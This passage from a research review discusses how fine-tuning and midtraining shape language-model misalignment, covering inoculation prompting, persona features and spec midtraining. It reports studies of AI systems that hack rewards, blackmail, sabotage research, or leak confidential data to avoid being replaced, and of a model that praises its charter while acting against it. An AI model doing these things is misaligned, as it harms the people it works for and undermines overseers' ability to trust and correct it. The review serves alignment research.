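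Researchers have also replaced the English request with an invented word. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned to associate such a word with unsafe behaviour through midtraining (training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning). Putting the word in the prompt raised a measure of misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51. Prompts that negated the request often still elicited misbehaviour, although the size of the effect varied widely between training runs. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train a new token and remove it at deployment so that users can't type it. They conclude that the harmful behaviour is still in the model, but that nobody can enter the input that triggers it. The method reduced cheating but failed on sycophancy and harassment.

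### Can an irrelevant sentence protect a model?

If models only learned to show a trait when a particular sentence is present, any fixed sentence might work. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that arbitrary sentences can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt omits them. Tan, Wichers and their colleagues found little or no benefit from irrelevant sentences, so the effect evidently depends on the set-up.

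Grant and colleagues compared the two explanations most directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious responses, then had another model rate how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100.

| Training | Evil score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Moderately evil responses, no request | 34.3 |
| Moderately evil responses, requests for evil | 2.0 |
| Extremely evil responses, no request | 91.7 |
| Extremely evil responses, requests for evil | 31.6 |

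After fine-tuning on the extreme responses, random sentences left 97 per cent of the evil in place and neutral instructions left 95 per cent. Requests for sycophancy left 66 per cent on average, but the score ranged from 12 to 84 depending on the wording. A random sentence marks the training examples as reliably as a request does, so marking them is not enough to remove the evil.

Other results from the same study suggest that the model learns to make the trait conditional on the request. For each training example, Grant and colleagues normally picked one of three requests at random. A single fixed request protected better, and larger sets protected less well. Explaining away doesn't predict this if all the requests elicit the trait equally, but a condition is easier to learn when the wording never changes. According to *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, rephrasing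 the request can restore wanted traits that a fixed request suppressed, but it often makes protection against the unwanted ones much weaker.

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributes. They also trained on evil responses in capital letters. Asking for evil doesn't elicit capitals, so explaining away shouldn't make capitals rarer. But the share of capitals fell from 99.4 to 54.8 per cent when the training prompts asked for evil, which implies that k was about 0.55. The evil score fell from 91.9 to 31.5. If the requests had only limited how much carried over, it would have fallen to about 51. The remaining 19 points or so could be due to explaining away, which would be about a third of the protection.

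This estimate assumes that evil and capitals carry over equally well. It also doesn't fit the results for random sentences, which should have given as much protection as any other condition but gave almost none. Perhaps a model makes its behaviour depend on a sentence only if the sentence is related to that behaviour. The sentence's meaning would then matter even when the model learns a condition.

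Requests had little effect on a model that was already evil. Further training on evil responses lowered its score by only 0.7 more with the set of three requests than without them. One would expect this from Bhalla and colleagues' formula, in which a request reduces what training adds but doesn't remove what is already there.

### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. Models sometimes find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to hack rewards in realistic training also became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that such hacks were acceptable reduced the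 broader misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent.

Permission to cheat looks more like a harmless reason than the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence does, because cheating with permission is hardly cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate cheating with bad character during pretraining, and that permission interrupts this association. But they tested the models without the permission, so the reduction in misalignment doesn't show whether it would have returned with the permission in place. They did find a form of conditional misalignment in models without inoculation. After safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

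Adding the permission afterwards, to attempts that the model had already made without it, and then fine-tuning on the result did not prevent misalignment. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of explaining away, because the cheating and the stated reason for it were the same as when the permission was there from the start. But attempts made without permission may differ in their details. A model that thinks it is breaking a rule may hide what it is doing, and permission to cheat doesn't explain the hiding.

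Dubiński and colleagues tested this idea on a smaller scale, with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers it had written itself when asked for them, repeating the request produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the training answers. Harmless and opposite instructions no longer had any effect after GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers. But a similar experiment on Qwen3-32B showed no such benefit.

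The models in Anthropic's experiments also reasoned in writing before they answered, which might have made the harmless reason explicit. In another trivia experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers from a model that had reasoned first. Repeating the request produced misaligned answers 3.1 per cent of the time when the training examples included the reasoning, and 6.3 per cent when the researchers had deleted it. In an earlier experiment without any reasoning, the rate was 18.4 per cent. Most of the reduction therefore occurred even when the training data contained no stated reason.

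Bhalla and colleagues' derivation doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where a hack earns the same reward with or without permission. In the ideal solution, training therefore multiplies the odds of cheating by the same factor in both cases. But the change in the probability of cheating depends on where it starts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives that the change in a trait's probability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its original probability. If training multiplies the odds by 4, for example, the probability of a hack rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but only from 99 to 99.7 or from 0.1 to 0.4. Once nearly every attempt is a hack, the attempts earn much the same reward, so training changes little. This suggests that if permission raises the probability of a rare hack to 50 per cent, it could speed up learning to cheat, a risk that fine-tuning on fixed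 responses doesn't share.

### Measuring a prior before training

A proper test of the Bayesian account would estimate the priors and likelihoods, then predict what fine-tuning does. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, come closest to measuring a prior. They sorted wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports into five levels of wrongness. Before training, they measured how much probability Qwen3.6-27B assigned to answers at each level when the alternative was the correct answer. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each level.

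The less plausible the answers were to the model before training, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 in all four subjects on one set of test questions. In maths, misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 per cent after training on the worst. This pattern would appear if the model were inferring the character of whoever wrote the answers, since an honest author might make a believable mistake but probably wouldn't give an absurd answer to a simple sum.

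Villegas-Suarez and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a model becomes misaligned when it has to state things it doesn't believe. They trained models on false versions of 12 news facts, either by having them assert the false version or by describing a world in which it was true. Training on the descriptions caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The Bayesian account can explain this too, because an honest author living in that world would state the same thing.

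These correlations don't amount to a fitted Bayesian model of fine-tuning. To fit one, researchers could have the language model play a helpful assistant and then a malicious one before fine-tuning, and record the probability it assigns to each training response in each role, with and without the request. Those probabilities would be the likelihoods, and the prior could come from how often the language model gives malicious answers before fine-tuning. Since fine-tuning doesn't treat thousands of examples as independent evidence, the Bayesian model would also need a parameter that sets how much each example counts. Researchers could estimate that parameter from one set of examples and use it to predict the rate of misaligned answers for other examples and requests before training on them.

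## Identical demonstrations preceded by different stated reasons

An assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie may value cheap things or American things, or may just like cream cheese. Its remarks about cheese don't give a language model trained on them enough information to determine which. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried supplying the reason in advance. Before fine-tuning a model on demonstrations, they midtrained it on a large collection of documents about its model spec, in which a developer describes how its models should behave.

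### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on documents that gave different reasons for the same set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on identical chats in which an assistant expressed the preferences.

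The first copy later favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Other copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the intended values less strongly.

This fits the prediction that a learner's priors determine what it infers from ambiguous demonstrations. But if the documents had only made one value more probable, the chats should have had no further effect, because an assistant with either value would make the same remarks about cheese. The documents must also have linked the cheese preferences to the value.

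Suppose there are three kinds of assistant. The first has no particular taste in cheese, the second likes cream cheese because it is affordable, and the third likes it for its own sake. Before the chats, suppose their probabilities are 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 without the documents, and 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 with them. The chats rule out the first kind, so the probability of the second kind becomes 0.10 without the documents and 0.90 with them. Without the chats, the documents raise that probability only from 0.01 to 0.09.

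On this account, documents and chats together should do more than the sum of their separate effects. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured the difference:

extra effect = T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is how strongly the model expresses the value. In the invented example, the extra effect is 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.72.

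Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. Of 12 comparisons, six showed a clear positive effect, one was marginal and five were not significant. The largest effect was 0.20. Their Llama model showed an effect of 0.16 for American culture but none for affordability. In three models, the documents about American culture worked better without the cheese chats than with them.

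The replication trained each model only once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. Still, it is better evidence that documents can instil a value than that they change what a model learns from the chats.

### What descriptions can do alone

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, had already found that descriptions of a behaviour can change how a model behaves, even without demonstrations. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then prompted the model to reply as each chatbot, leaving the description out of the prompt.

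When the training data repeated a single sentence describing each chatbot, the model performed the right task at most 6 per cent of the time. An untrained model did so 2 per cent of the time, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description, the rate rose to 17 per cent. The models were better at recalling a description than at acting on it, and smaller models were especially poor at acting on it.

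In another experiment, two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of the chatbots. When one source had described 75 per cent of the chatbots in the training data correctly, GPT-3 repeated that source's description of new chatbots 92 per cent of the time. The model had evidently learned which source was more reliable, though the test required it only to recall a description.

In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested the effect of descriptions that conflicted with demonstrations. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on chats in which the assistant refused to give medical advice, along with statements that it should give advice about certain body parts, which the chats never mentioned. The statements raised the log-odds of a reply starting with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" by 0.58. Meinke and Evans equate this to a rise from 1 to 3 per cent, but a shift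 of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise 1 per cent to just under 2 per cent.

### Agents that might lose their jobs

Li and colleagues tried their method on a more serious problem, in which a model handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an AI should distrust the idea that ends justify means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning demonstrations were ordinary conversations with a single reply each and no tools.

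The table shows how often the models did something harmful.

| Model | Before | After demonstrations with written reasoning | After documents and the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the published versions of these models and got similar results for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, they measured a small improvement, from 14 per cent without the documents to 11 per cent with them.

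The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations a model needed. With them, Qwen2.5 achieved about the same rate using a fortieth of the fine-tuning data. But Qwen3 did about as well without the documents when it had enough demonstrations that included reasoning. A Bayesian learner would show the same pattern, because the prior matters less as informative evidence accumulates.

Li and colleagues tested whether explanations help more than rules by writing three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third was as long as the second but added more detailed subrules instead. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced harmful behaviour.

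Explanations were better than bare rules or subrules at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. A bare rule is compatible with several purposes, including some that would permit the harmful act, and an explanation specifies which purpose the author had in mind. Subrules also narrow the possibilities, but only for the situations they cover.

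### Choosing crews for trading ships

Baines and colleagues wanted a task with few associations from pretraining, so they invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. A clerk might follow a charter that never mentions money. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties. Another clerk might maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

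The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of clerk or the other. They trained a control copy on unrelated text, then trained all the copies on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. These demonstrations are equally probable under either motive, like the walker's left turns when the right road is closed.

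In other versions, the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the charter and profit favoured different crews and the clerk chose according to one of them. The table shows which crew the models chose when the two motives conflicted. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that named the charter's crew, then the percentage that named the cheapest. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

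| Documents | Ambiguous demonstrations only | With 164 that favour profit | With 164 that favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

After ambiguous demonstrations, each model mostly followed the motive in its documents. Just 164 conflicting demonstrations then led the charter model to usually choose the cheapest crew. Increasing the charter documents to a billion tokens made little difference, and the model still followed the charter only 17 per cent of the time. When 164 demonstrations favoured the charter, the profit model lost most of its preference but still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often.

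### How much evidence is in one demonstration?

A fall from 90 to 13 per cent looks like a defeat for the idea that documents supply a prior. But Bayes' rule allows a small amount of evidence from each of many examples to overturn a strong prior. Suppose we treat the rate of charter choices as the model's posterior probability that a clerk follows the charter, and everything else as the probability of a profit motive. The conflicting demonstrations then have to reduce the odds by a factor of about 60:

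(0.90 / 0.10) / (0.13 / 0.87) ≈ 60

If all 164 choices of the cheapest crew count equally, each has to be only about 2.5 per cent more probable from a clerk who wants profit than from one who follows the charter, a likelihood ratio of 60^(1/164), or about 1.025.

The real likelihood ratio should be far larger. If a profit-seeking clerk picks the cheapest crew with probability 0.98 in these cases and a charter-following clerk does so with probability 0.02, the ratio is 49. An observer using this ratio would lower the probability of the charter motive from 0.90 to 0.16 after one demonstration and to less than 0.01 after a second. The fine-tuned model gave the conflicting demonstrations far less weight than this observer would.

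The calculation is crude because it compares two separately trained models, each from a single training run, and assumes that only two motives are possible, that the demonstrations are independent, and that a choice rate reveals a degree of belief. Baines and colleagues have evidence against the last assumption. When they varied the price of the charter's crew, the model trained on conflicting demonstrations chose that crew less often at higher prices. If 13 per cent were the probability of a strict charter motive, the price would make no difference. The model seems to have learned something closer to a compromise, in which it follows the charter when doing so is cheap.

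The other models in the table allow a second check, because under Bayes' rule the same evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the prior. The 164 demonstrations in favour of profit reduced the odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest one by a factor of 81 in the charter model but 12 in the control. If the odds in the charter model had also fallen by a factor of 12, it would have chosen the two crews about equally often. The 164 demonstrations in favour of the charter had more consistent effects, raising the odds by a factor of 13 in the control and 15 in the profit model.

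Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, departed further from the rule. After ambiguous demonstrations, the copy trained on charter documents followed the charter 75 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the control. After demonstrations in favour of profit, it followed the charter 5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the control, so the conflicting demonstrations reversed the effect of the prior.

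The documents may have changed the likelihoods as well as the prior. They describe clerks whose whole purpose is to apply the charter exactly, so a single departure from it is strong evidence that a clerk is not of this kind. The control model's hypotheses about what else the clerk might be doing would have been vaguer, so a cheap choice would have been less informative. If this is right, documents about clerks who occasionally depart from the charter should produce a preference that persists better through conflicting demonstrations. Baines and colleagues did not test this.

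They ran a similar experiment with Li and colleagues' spec, replacing 2 per cent of the demonstrations for Qwen2.5 with responses that violated the spec. Harmful behaviour rose from 6 to 31 per cent in the model trained on the documents, and from 44 to 65 per cent in the model without them. The documents still helped a great deal, but their advantage, measured in odds, shrank from a factor of about 12 to 4.

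### Rules that no demonstration used

A learner that has inferred a goal should pursue it in situations the demonstrations left out. Baines and colleagues tested this with demonstrations that omitted two of the charter's seven rules for choosing between crews, including the weekly limit of three voyages. Every demonstration followed the charter in a case where profit favoured a different crew.

GLM-4.5-Air learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly whether or not it was trained on the charter documents. When one of the other two rules decided the case, it chose the right crew 53 per cent of the time with that training and 19 per cent without it. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37 and 26 per cent. The demonstrations are equally consistent with a clerk who follows all seven rules and one who follows only five, but the documents describe only a clerk who follows all seven. An observer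 who had absorbed the documents should therefore have applied the other two rules nearly every time.

Much of the benefit of the documents also seems to come from demonstrations inside them. About half of the charter documents worked through a specific case. When the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 37 per cent of the time after ambiguous demonstrations, down from 65 per cent. The control followed it 22 per cent of the time, so explaining why clerks follow the charter still had some effect without the worked cases.

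Baines and colleagues found an even less favourable result with an invented programming language called Python 4. Midtraining documents taught its rules, and fine-tuning used only half of them. During fine-tuning, the models used the other half less, and the rate fell from 75 to 50 per cent in the largest model. The researchers had chosen problems whose solutions didn't call for those rules, so an inverse planner should not treat a programmer's failure to use them as evidence. The models may simply have forgotten the rules they had no chance to practise.

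### When training rewards the right crew

In the experiments so far, the models learned from fixed demonstrations. Baines and colleagues also trained a version of Gemma 4 with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing the right crew in ambiguous cases. The rewards were the same for both motives, so they should not have weakened the documents' influence. But when the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised its rate of charter choices by only 8 percentage points over the control, a much smaller gain than with demonstrations.

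When the model did reason in writing, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting the documents word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues can't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Other results on later training are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment from March 2026 on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on stories and articles about AIs that behave well, and another on similar texts about AIs that behave badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, the two copies scored about the same on most tests of behaviour in chat. Both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither.

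OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make good and bad behaviour more salient to the model. If so, the documents' topic would matter more than the conduct they describe, which doesn't fit the idea that the model learns from the documents what sort of character to expect.

The subject of the later training matters too. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), models that acquired compassion for animals during midtraining kept it after training on code but lost some of it after training to be helpful. It isn't obvious why an observer would take helpful answers as evidence against compassion.

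### Praising the charter and picking the cheapest crew

The model that had learned to choose the cheapest crew still expressed support for the charter. Baines and colleagues compared its answers in conversation with those of the model that followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The two models described the charter's rules about equally accurately and were about equally likely to recite them when asked how they would choose a crew. They were also about equally likely to favour rules over profit in unrelated situations, such as whether to keep a promise to a supplier when another is cheaper.

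This is harder for the Bayesian account to explain than the reversal itself. If a model infers one goal for the clerk and uses it to predict both words and actions, evidence that changes the actions should also change the words. We could add the hypothesis that the clerk praises the charter but chooses the cheapest crew. The demonstrations can't rule this out, because they show only which crew the clerk picked. But an observer who allows words and actions to come from separate goals can no longer use one to predict the other, and inferring a goal is useful largely because the goal applies in more than one situation.

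A simpler explanation is that the demonstrations changed how the model performs one task, and conversations about the charter didn't resemble that task. This would fit the local personas that Zhao and colleagues proposed. Baines and colleagues also tried reminding charter-trained models to act as dispatch clerks or to follow the charter. Neither reminder helped much, but giving the models the full text of the charter did. Berglund and colleagues had similarly found with the invented chatbots that a model can learn what a description contains without acting on it.

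In other cases, training on actions can affect what a model says about itself. Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples such as risky economic decisions, without ever describing the pattern, and the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. Unlike those models, the clerk models had first trained on documents that described a different motive, and 164 demonstrations may have been too few to outweigh so much text about the charter. An experiment could vary the number of conflicting demonstrations and measure whether the model's statements eventually change and how far they lag behind its choices.

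### Good behaviour with and without deliberation

Demonstrations can also include the reasons for the behaviour they show. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. In situations where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers first collected about 10,000 of the model's responses to similar situations, keeping only those in which it behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate of misbehaviour to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, and removed the instruction before training. These responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. Training on the best set reduced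 the rate to about 3 per cent, and a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1 per cent.

A model might decline to blackmail someone because blackmail is wrong, because it might get caught, or because it never considered the idea. The refusal alone fits all three explanations, and the deliberation before it helps distinguish them. But the comparison in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* does not cleanly separate the effect of reasons from that of actions. In the shorter account, the researchers rewrote the responses to include deliberation, but in the longer one they sampled new responses, which may have differed in other ways. The model was also trained to produce the deliberation, so it may have learned to think about ethics before acting, and made better choices as a result, without inferring anything about motives.

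A second set of examples is more informative because the assistant takes no action and only gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of well-behaved responses, and the new model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The examples contained no refusals to blackmail for the model to copy, so something about the advice must have carried over to its own decisions. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude revised each response to fit Anthropic's constitution for it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

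The constitution describes the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about it and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent. Under the persona selection model, such texts make well-behaved characters more probable before fine-tuning starts. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Here too, the models' answers depended on the wording of the question. They answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, so they had not fully connected what they knew about Claude to themselves.

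An appendix mentions a variation that resembles inoculation prompting in reverse. Placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training reduced misbehaviour by more. Inverse planning would predict this, because someone who behaves well despite orders to behave badly probably cares more about behaving well, just as an agent that jumps a higher barrier probably wants what is on the other side more. The formula of Bhalla and colleagues also predicts it, without any inference about motives, because when an instruction makes good behaviour less probable, training has to raise that probability by more.

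## Measurements inside fine-tuned models: inference or a by-product of training

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it has inferred something about a character or whether training has only made larger updates to its weights. Some have therefore measured what changes inside a model during fine-tuning.

Nadaf describes two accounts of why fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject changes its behaviour on others. On the inference account, the training examples are evidence about their author. The model uses its estimate of the author on every subject, so training on bad medical advice can change how it answers questions about politics. On the accumulation account, training adjusts the weights to make the examples more probable. Some of those adjustments also affect unrelated behaviour, and the broad change is their combined effect.

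If the inference account is right, the model should have a general representation of authors before fine-tuning, and blocking that representation should prevent the broad change. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over several subjects should make the model worse, because someone who gives bad advice about both medicine and money is probably bad in general. If the change is only a by-product of training, spreading the data should weaken it, and blocking one representation should matter less because training can change many others.

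When the training prompts ask for insecure code for a class, the accumulation account also predicts fewer side effects, because the request leaves less for training to change. This comparison therefore separates the accounts less well than it seems to.

### The same words from two speakers

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that Nadaf studied, the list has 5,120 numbers. A direction is a pattern of change in these numbers, and a subspace contains all the combinations of a few directions.

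Nadaf first had the model answer questions about medicine, finance, sport and code. The model then read each answer twice, once after a description of its writer as reckless and harmful, and once after a description of them as cautious and helpful. Since the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations had to come from the description. For each subject, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference.

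The persona subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while random subspaces would overlap by less than 0.001. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal or casual, overlapped more, at 0.80. But only about 18 per cent of what the persona subspaces shared lay within the style subspace, so the model does not represent recklessness merely as a way of writing.

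The model therefore had a representation of reckless and cautious writers that carried over between subjects, as the inference account requires. It had already been trained as a chat assistant, so this doesn't show that the representation came from pretraining.

### The first training step

Nadaf then tested whether insecure code starts to push a model towards misalignment at the very first step of training. The test used questions unrelated to code, each with a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. The margin for a question is

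M = log P(misaligned answer | question) − log P(aligned answer | question)

Let ∇M be the change in the weights that raises the margin fastest, and let u be the change that the first training step makes. The match between them is

cos = (∇M · u) / (‖∇M‖ × ‖u‖)

A positive value means the step makes the misaligned answer more probable relative to the aligned one, and a negative value means the opposite. The training algorithm's first step changes nearly every weight by the same amount, up or down, so a dataset that produces larger gradients does not get a larger step. The class request therefore does not score lower just because it leaves less to learn.

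| Text used for the first step | Average match with the direction that raises the margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, no reason given | 0.0194 |
| The same code, requested for a class | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code, responses paired with the wrong prompts | 0.0317 |
| None (random direction) | 0.000003 |

When Nadaf compared the two versions of the insecure code question by question, the version without a reason raised the margin about 7 per cent more. The difference went the same way in 69 per cent of 75 groups of questions, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The version without a reason also raised the margin significantly more than secure code did, but the class version did not. This fits the inference account, on which a class request should cancel whatever the insecure code suggests about its author. A request for bad behaviour,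 as in inoculation prompting, also reduced the push towards misaligned answers, and a scrambled version of the request had only about a tenth of the effect.

Training on harmless chat raised the margin more than training on either version of the insecure code, and training on mismatched prompts and responses raised it even more. Bad intent can't explain these increases, and Nadaf doesn't know what does. By the end of training, the margin had risen by an average of 39.5 with insecure code and 35.0 with the class version, so the reason for the code made a small difference compared with the increase that almost any text produces.

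The models' answers don't support the inference account. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. The share of misaligned answers was 1.8 to 5.2 per cent after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the class version, which gives a harmless reason for the code. If anything, the harmless reason made misaligned answers more common, the opposite of its effect on GPT-4o.

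These rates are low, and the judge used only about ten distinct scores, so small differences in scoring could matter. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates for the same answers change substantially with the judge or threshold used. That is a reason to give the reversal little weight, but it doesn't make the small difference at the first step more important. Nadaf works alone and studied only one model, so other researchers need to repeat both results on other models.

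### Removing the persona subspace and adding it back

Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations at three layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, then restored normal processing for the test. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent.

Adding the reckless direction to the original model, without any fine-tuning, had the opposite effect. As Nadaf increased the direction's strength, misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4 per cent, and nearly all the answers remained coherent. A random direction of the same strength produced no misalignment.

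However, the model trained without the subspace also failed to learn to give bad advice, scoring zero compared with 0.90 after ordinary fine-tuning. Perhaps a model must be able to represent a reckless adviser to learn to act like one. The accumulation account then predicts the same result, because a model that hasn't learned to give bad advice won't have the by-products of learning it.

The injection's 45.4 per cent result is also less surprising than it looks, because the direction came from telling the model that a writer was reckless, and adding it should work much like repeating that description. The injection shows one way to make the model misaligned, but fine-tuning may work differently. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared.

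In an experiment Nadaf cites, Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent. Like the instruction to be ruthless, the steering may have made the responses stronger evidence about their author, or it may simply have meant that training had to change the model more. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model in each condition.

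Spreading bad data over four subjects gave mixed results. Misaligned answers became more probable than expected from the subjects' separate effects, which favours inference. But Nadaf found the reverse with the full margin, which also takes the aligned answers into account. Models trained on all four subjects gave misaligned answers 26.9 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent for models trained on one subject, a difference that could be due to chance. A model trained on only code and finance reached 41 per cent.

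### Persona features in GPT-4o

Nadaf decided in advance to look for reckless and cautious writers. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead started with the changes that fine-tuning had made. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. It learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text.

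Researchers gave 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code, and ranked the model's features by how much their activity increased. They then tested the top 1,000 by adding each one to the original model's activations. This left ten features that made GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.

The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. In their main comparison, its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

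Training on cartoonishly wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction more strongly than training on subtly wrong advice, which tended to activate a feature for understatement. This fits the idea that the model distinguishes someone who is joking from someone who is deceiving, but the comparison used only one training run per dataset.

The toxic persona feature became more active when as little as 5 per cent of the training data was bad. The model still scored zero for misalignment at that level, and misalignment appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The model may have been changing gradually before its answers showed it. This would be expected if evidence about the author were building up, but also if a by-product of training were growing.

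Recovery is harder to explain as a steady accumulation of evidence. About 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment caused by 6,000 examples of insecure code. An observer who gave all examples equal weight would still think the author malicious. An observer who thinks authors can change might give recent examples more weight, but that adds another assumption to the model. The speed of recovery may also depend on surface details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces the quick recoveries in its own experiments largely to differences in response length.

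Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens whichever personas make the training responses more probable, along with those personas' other habits. This explanation combines the two accounts. Training strengthens whatever reduces the model's errors, without any inference about who wrote the responses. But in this case it strengthens a representation of a character, so the result can look like an inference.

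### Where the features come from

Vetter and colleagues looked for similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Of 126 features that seemed relevant from their descriptions, 25 caused misalignment when added. The strongest, which responds to requests for an uncensored or evil assistant, made a Gemma model misaligned in 62 per cent of its answers, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice had reached at most 35 per cent. Features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never caused misalignment.

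To learn what the features might represent, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated them. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. Many came from blogs and fan pages. This suggests that the models could have learned about such characters from ordinary web text. However, the companies have not published their training data, and a document can activate a feature without helping to create it.

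Vetter and colleagues tested whether the prompts and responses based on such documents caused misalignment only because of their format. They made another set in the same format from randomly chosen documents and trained Gemma 3 on each set with the same settings. The model gave misaligned answers 10.4 per cent of the time after training on the set about villains and domination, and 4.0 per cent of the time after training on the random set, so the difference must come from the subject matter.

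### Does every character become less distinct?

If fine-tuning only makes the Assistant a worse character, the model should play other characters just as well as before. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Davi Costa and Renato Vicente tested this on four large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model answered 30 questions about morality ten times as each of 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide.

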